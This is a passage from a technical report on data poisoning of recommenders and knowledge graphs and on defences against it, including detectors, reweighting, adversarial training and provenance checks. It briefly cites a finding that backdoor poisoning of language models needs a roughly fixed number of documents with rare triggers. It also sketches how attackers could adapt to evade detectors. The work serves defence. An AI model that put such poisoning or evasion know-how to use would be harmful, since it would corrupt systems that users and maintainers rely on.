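Other certificates address related problems. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025) uses randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to a model's input and certifies its output against small changes to that input. Poisoning differs because an edited training fact can change the model's parameters. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) describes certificates that guarantee a prediction will stay the same if an attacker adds or deletes no more than a certain number of links in a graph. These apply to models that classify the graph's nodes, not to models that rank missing facts. *AuditVotes* (2025) notes that such certificates for graph models trade off accuracy and robustness.

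A proof that effective attacks are hard to compute would be another form of protection. There are exponentially many possible attacks, as Li, Di and Chen also point out, but this doesn't prove that the problem is hard, because an algorithm might find the best attack without checking every candidate. An attacker also doesn't need the best attack, and the experiments in earlier sections show that approximate methods can find effective ones.

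### A share of the data or a fixed number?

Souly and colleagues (2025) found that attacks on language models needed about the same number of poisoned documents however large the training set was. If the same is true of recommenders and knowledge graphs, larger platforms are not safer, and measuring attack budgets as a percentage of users overstates how much poisoned data an attack on them needs.

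The theorems give different answers because they guarantee different things. Yan and Van Roy's bound depends only on the share of the data that is manipulated, so ten times as much honest data can offset about ten times as much fake data. The Influence Limiter caps the damage from a given number of accounts, regardless of how many honest users there are.

PORE can guarantee protection against at most about 2.4 × n/s fake users, where n is the number of users on the platform and s is the number in each subset used to train a recommender. If a platform with a million users kept its subsets at 500 users, the limit would be about 4,800 fake users, or roughly half a percent of the total. If it trained each recommender on 21 percent of its users, as on MovieLens-100K, the limit would be ten fake users, however many users the platform had. A real attack might need many more fake users than these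 limits to succeed.

For most attacks in this report, the amount of clean data about the target probably matters more than the size of the whole dataset. In the simplified TransE model, for example, only the real facts about Einstein hold his vector in place, so adding millions of facts about other people would make it only slightly harder to move. A shop that gains customers but keeps the same catalogue collects more data on each item, so an attacker should need more fake users. If the catalogue grows as fast as the customer base, the number of fake users needed may stay about the same.

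This could also explain the result for language models. If an attacker's trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, adding more ordinary text provides almost no evidence against the planted association. The closest equivalent in a recommender is the attack by Ning and colleagues, which puts an unusual marker in product titles. AlignPoison's triggers are popular products with plenty of real data, so its attacker should need more fake histories as the shop grows.

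Experiments that vary the share of fake users within one dataset, as the CLeaR study does from 1 to 5 percent, can't settle the question. A better test would be to add the same number of fake users to samples of different sizes from one large shop and compare the target's hit ratio in each. It would need two versions, one with a fixed catalogue and one with a catalogue that grows with the number of customers.

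## Detecting poisoned data and training models that resist it

The guarantees in the previous section cover only small poisoning budgets and a few kinds of model, so shops and graph maintainers rely mostly on defences without proofs. They can remove suspicious accounts or edits before training, give suspicious examples less weight during training, train the model to tolerate disturbances, and check its output after release. Each step risks discarding honest data along with poisoned data.

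### Spreading suspicion from known fakes

*Catch the Black Sheep* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2015) introduced Fraudulent Action Propagation (FAP), a detector meant to work against any attack method. FAP treats a shop's records as a network that links users to the items they chose. It starts from a few suspected fake users, called seeds, and repeatedly passes suspicion from users to their items and from those items to the other users who chose them.

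In a simplified version, an item's suspicion score is the average over its buyers, and a user's score is the average over the items they bought. For example, a known fake account starts with a score of 1 and all other accounts start at 0. The fake account has bought a crime novel, which one other account bought, and a popular phone charger, which nine honest customers bought. The novel therefore scores 0.5 and the charger 0.1. If the novel's other buyer also bought guitar strings that nobody else bought, that account scores (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. A customer who bought the charger and a tent scores only 0.05. Fake users are therefore harder to detect when their filler items are popular, because the many honest buyers lower the average.

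Feng, Yang and colleagues, in *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?*, ran FAP with ten seeds against several attacks on MovieLens-1M. With 60 fake users, or 1 percent, it detected all of the CLeaR fakes, 94 percent of bandwagon fakes, 72 percent of random fakes and 54 percent of AIA fakes. Across one full set of tests on this dataset, detection ranged from 20 to 100 percent and false alarms from 0 to 2.5 percent. The smallest attacks had 20 fake users. If the seeds were known fakes, they made up half of the fake users in those attacks, so FAP's 52 percent detection of AIA at that size means it found almost no others.

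How well FAP detects attacks also depends on the data. *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data* (2023) reports that FAP performed poorly on Yelp reviews but found most attacks on the film site FilmTrust, and that fake users are easier to find in denser data. Items are also easier to promote when data are sparse, so FAP works worst on the data most vulnerable to attack.

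Feng and colleagues' detector, STOP, links users who rated the same items, sets aside those with little connection to likely attackers, and learns a boundary around normal behaviour. In their main comparison, it caught at least 97 percent of fake users in all but one setting, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent or less. But when fake users made up 0.1 percent of the Douban dataset, the largest share Mao and colleagues allow their attacker, STOP missed every fake user in four of nine attacks. STOP compares users in pairs, so its running time grows with the square of the number of users. It took 32 minutes on MovieLens-1M, so a million users would take well over a year on the same server.

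Other detectors look for suspicious groups. *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage* (Hooi, Shin and colleagues, 2017) presents one for fake accounts that hide behind ordinary activity. In a Twitter network of 1.47 billion links, it found more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had tweets showing that they used follower-buying services. Fake users who share only one target item are harder to spot this way because they form a sparse group. A common measure of density divides the number of links in a group by its total number of users and items. Sixty fake users with one shared target score 60/61, or about 1, while sixty film fans who have all seen the same 50 films score 3,000/110, or about 27.

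### How FAP did against AlignPoison

Zhang, Duan and colleagues ran FAP on data poisoned by AlignPoison, their conditional attack on generative recommenders. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of honest users, FAP caught between 0.0 and 1.2 percent of the fake users, depending on the dataset, the budget and how they built the network. Flagging 1 percent of accounts at random would catch about 1 percent of the fakes, so FAP did no better than chance, and did worse in ten of the twelve settings.

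The test was hard for FAP because its five seed users were not known fakes. Zhang, Duan and colleagues picked them according to how active they were, how many items they had chosen and how rare those items were. If the five were honest, FAP spread suspicion from the wrong people. The result therefore applies to a shop that has not yet identified any of the attacker's accounts. FAP might do better once the shop has identified some.

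A second detector measured how unusual each history looked in the recommender's internal vectors. Given one fake and one honest history, it ranked the fake as more suspicious 64 to 71 percent of the time, and 88 to 94 percent for bandwagon fakes.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues did not systematically study defences, which they describe as outside their scope, and they left out a simple check that might work well. All of AlignPoison's fake histories for a target end in the same trigger item followed by the target. On the MicroLens videos, each target appears only one to five times in the clean data, and the attack adds perhaps 10 or 20 more appearances, all immediately after that trigger. A shop could look for such pairs without judging any account. The attacker could respond by putting the pair in only some of the fake histories, as Mao and colleagues do in a variant of their own attack, but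 that variant promotes its targets less than the original attack does.

### Why a 1 percent false-alarm rate is too high

Fake users are rare, so even a detector with a low false alarm rate can flag more honest users than fake ones. The table shows results for three detectors on a site with a million honest users and 5,000 fake ones. The first has AlignPoison's best-case detection rate, and the other two are hypothetical.

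| Fakes detected | False-alarm rate | Fake users flagged | Honest users flagged | Flagged users who are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 1% | 60 | 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 90% | 1% | 4,500 | 10,000 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.05% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |

In the first row, the flagged accounts are hardly more likely to be fake than accounts drawn at random, of which 0.5 percent are fake. A detector that catches 90 percent of the fakes still flags two honest customers for each fake one. For nine in ten of its flags to be correct, it needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.05 percent, which is three people on MovieLens-1M. Experiments on datasets of that size can't measure such a low rate reliably. Feng and colleagues often report a false-alarm rate of 0.000 for STOP, but a rate that rounds to 0.000 could still mean up to 500 false alarms per million honest accounts.

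### Giving suspicious users less weight

Wrongly flagging a real user does less harm if the shop keeps the account open and only reduces its influence on the model. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes training methods that learn a confidence level for each example. *LoRec* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to sequential recommenders and uses a language model to help judge how suspicious each user is.

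LoRec trains a second network, the calibrator, alongside the recommender. The calibrator uses a user's history and the recommender's predictions at each step to estimate the probability that the user is fake. It learns from simulated bandwagon fakes, equal in number to 10 percent of the users, and from the real data, in which every user is labeled genuine. Some of those labels may be wrong, so an extra term in the loss discourages extreme estimates.

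A calibrator trained only on fake users from bandwagon attacks might miss other attacks. LoRec therefore also gives a Llama 2 language model the titles and categories of each user's items and prompts it to estimate how likely the user is to be a fraudster. It turns the language model's output into a vector and trains the calibrator's summary of the user to point in a similar direction, rather than using the answer directly as a verdict.

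LoRec keeps a running score ξ for each user and weights the user's data by σ(ξ) divided by the starting value of σ(ξ). At each update, the threshold is the average estimated probability. Users above the threshold lose 1 point, and everyone else gains a/(1 − a), where a is the share of users above it. For example, if ξ starts at 2, four updates above the threshold lower it to −2 and reduce the user's weight from 1 to 0.14.

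A user who is above the threshold in a fraction f of the updates changes on average by

−f + (1 − f) × a/(1 − a).

This is negative whenever f is greater than a. LoRec therefore lowers the weight of any user it suspects more than average, and there will usually be such users even in a dataset with no fake ones. Zhang, Sun and colleagues prove that the weights of honest users rise on average and those of fake users fall, but only if the estimates follow certain skewed distributions. The proof doesn't rule out lower weights for individual honest customers with odd histories, such as someone who buys gifts for a large family.

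The experiments used SASRec with text descriptions of the items, 1 percent fake users and five very unpopular targets. The table shows the average percentage of users in Amazon's video game data who had a given target in their top 50. Without an attack, this was zero.

| Defence | Random | Bandwagon | Huang and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.889 | 0.904 | 0.458 | 0.858 |
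| APR (adversarial training) | 0.377 | 0.756 | 0.449 | 0.362 |
| ADVTrain (adversarial training) | 0.962 | 1.170 | 0.336 | 0.713 |
| GraphRfi (fraud detector) | 0.819 | 0.895 | 0.506 | 0.950 |
| Language model alone | 0.303 | 0.235 | 0.319 | 0.432 |
| LoRec | 0.068 | 0.105 | 0.103 | 0.080 |

Under the bandwagon attack, LoRec cut the number of users shown each target game from about 556 to 65. Recommending 50 of the 33,243 games to each user at random would show each target to 0.15 percent of users, so the attacks did worse than chance under LoRec. Under the random attack on art supplies, LoRec lowered the share of users shown each target from 5.6 to 0.6 percent, still about seven times chance. The language model helps most against attacks unlike the bandwagon fakes in the training examples.

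Random and bandwagon attacks were much more effective here than in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. The list here had 50 places instead of ten, which explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

On average, LoRec did little harm to recommendations for honest users. On a clean news dataset, the share of users whose true next item was in the top ten was 11.29 percent without LoRec and 11.33 percent with it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the honest users whose weight LoRec reduced, the group in which any harm would appear. LoRec also requires the shop to run a language model on every user's history.

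### Practising on simulated attacks

In adversarial training, a model practises on attacks while it learns. The most direct version would add simulated fake users in every round, choose the ones that do the most damage, and train the recommender to work well in spite of them. But that puts the expensive two-level search that attackers face inside the defender's training loop. Most methods disturb the model's vectors instead. The standard one, Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR), minimises

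L(θ) + λL(θ + δ),

where L is the ordinary loss, λ sets how much the practice counts, and δ is the disturbance up to a fixed length ε that raises the loss most.

In the running example, the camper's vector is (0.8, 0.3), and the gas canister outscores the crime novel by 0.57. If ε is 0.1 and only the camper's vector moves, the worst disturbance cuts the lead to 0.47. Training on the disturbed vector widens the lead more than ordinary training would, so an attacker has a larger lead to overcome.

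This training doesn't closely resemble a promotion attack, which promotes one item and leaves most other recommendations unchanged. This may be why APR more than halved the success of the random attack in the table above but barely affected the success of Huang and colleagues' attack. APR also lowered accuracy on the clean news data from 11.29 to 10.25 percent, a relative loss of about a tenth. ADVTrain, which trains on altered histories of real users, made both the random and the bandwagon attack more successful.

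APR applies equal perturbations to every user, although most attacks affect only a minority of users. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trained non-sequential recommenders on poisoned Gowalla check-in data and checked ten times during training which users had a target item in their top 50 recommendations. Most users never had one, and almost none had one at every check. The users whose own choices the model fitted best were the most likely to be affected, presumably because a model that closely learns their real patterns also learns the planted ones.

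The training method VAT applies larger disturbances to users the model fits well and smaller ones to the rest. On average, it improved accuracy by 12.4 percent, which seems to benefit honest users, and reduced the success of attacks by 21.5 percent, which leaves almost four-fifths of that success intact.

### Checking facts before a model learns them

Maintainers of a knowledge graph can screen facts instead of accounts. An error detector scores each fact for plausibility, using a KGE model, logical rules or both, and sends the lowest-scoring ones to an editor. Errors, like fake users, are rare, so false alarms can outnumber real detections. Among the 24 million Wikidata edits that Heindorf and colleagues studied, a detector with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would flag about 239,000 honest edits, more than twice the number of vandalism cases they found.

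Confidence-weighted training keeps every fact but multiplies its loss by a confidence between 0 and 1. In the simplified version of TransE from an earlier section, Einstein's vector is the average of the ideal positions of his facts, and weighting by confidence makes this a weighted average. With three real facts, a planted fact about opera moved the vector a quarter of a unit. If the planted fact has a confidence of 0.2 and the real ones have 1, it moves the vector only 0.2/3.2, or a sixteenth of a unit.

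Researchers usually test these methods by replacing entities in true facts at random. Such errors are scattered, so the true facts around each one expose it. An attacker's facts can back one another up. Suppose the attacker plants three facts with the same ideal position as the opera fact. Einstein's vector moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.1, 0.8), and the squared distances are now:

| Fact about Einstein | Distance before the attack | Distance after the attack |
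|---|---|---|
| Field, physics (true) | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| Award, Nobel Prize (true) | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Instrument, violin (true) | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Each planted fact | 1.00 | 0.25 |

A method that used the poisoned model to estimate confidence would rate the planted facts as more reliable than the true fact about physics, but a model trained before the edits would still give the planted facts the worst scores. Good results on random errors are therefore weak evidence that a method protects against deliberately chosen poison. Maintainers should screen new facts with a model trained before those facts were added.

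In a test against deliberately chosen poisoned data, Guo's voting method greatly reduced the success of the MaSS attack, but the attacker had not adapted to the voting.

Checks on where a fact came from don't depend on whether the fact is plausible. Suppose a graph limits each editor's facts about an entity to a combined weight of 1. The three planted facts then move Einstein a quarter of a unit instead of half, which is too little to make "painter" a better fit than "scientist". To get around the limit, the attacker needs three accounts that look unrelated. A graph built from scientific papers could similarly require two independent papers for each link. That would stop a single false abstract of the kind Scorpius plants, but it would also drop every true finding that only one paper reports.

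Deletions are easier to handle. A maintainer who keeps old copies of the graph can list every missing fact and ask why it was removed. This check takes little effort and covers the kind of change that did the most damage on WordNet data. Redundancy in the graph also protects predictions against deletions, but less so in sparse graphs.

### Finding and removing poison after training

Some poisoned data will get through, so a shop should also compare each new model with the previous one. Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect a conditional attack, which affects only users who have just chosen the trigger. For each popular product, the shop could instead give both models the same histories ending in that product and look for items that the new model ranks much higher, as happened with the hose clamp in the AlignPoison example. New and seasonal products will also rise, so someone would have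 to check which accounts caused the change.

Once the shop knows which data are fake, the most reliable remedy is to delete them and retrain. A quicker one is to estimate their effect with the influence function and subtract it from the trained model. In the earlier one-parameter example, campers chose the crime novel in 20 of 100 real choices, and 60 planted choices raised its predicted probability from 20 to 50 percent. Subtracting the estimated influence of the planted choices lowers it only to 32 percent, because the estimate assumes a small change. A better correction computes the gradient and curvature of the loss on the real data alone and moves the parameter to the minimum estimated from them. One such step gives 23 percent and a second gives 20 percent.

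Both remedies depend on finding the poisoned data. If the shop identifies only 30 of the 60 planted choices, even full retraining leaves the novel with 50 of the remaining 130 choices, or 38 percent. Removing every fake order may also slightly reduce accuracy, since some of them help the model learn.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these tests used attacks that were not adapted to the defence. LoRec was tested against four existing attacks in which the attacker didn't know the recommender's architecture or parameters, and none was designed to fool the calibrator or the language model. STOP was also tested against existing attacks. FAP failed against AlignPoison, even though AlignPoison isn't designed to evade it.

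An attacker who knew about LoRec could screen fake histories with a similar language model, using the same question, and keep only those it did not flag as suspicious. An attack that learns from rewards, such as LOKI, could subtract a penalty from the reward when a history looks suspicious. Both changes would limit the attacker's choice of items and probably weaken the promotion, but only an experiment could show by how much. Paid shoppers with genuine histories would be even harder to detect with a language model.

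Some attackers already adapt to detectors in general. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) describes an attack that copies attributes such as age and occupation from real users, generates ratings to match, and trains the generator against a network that classifies profiles as real or fake. Huang and colleagues found that their own attack still worked on a recommender protected by a detector that examines rating scores.

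RATA is the clearest example of an attack designed to evade a specific check. Banerjee and colleagues built it to get past maintainers who look for implausible facts. It was about as effective against TransE as the original attack, although a strict threshold might still catch some of its planted facts.

A certified guarantee like that of Jia and colleagues holds, within its limits, even against an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works. Restricting accounts and requiring independent sources give no such guarantee about the recommendations, but an attacker who knows about these measures still has to pay for more accounts or get another false paper accepted.
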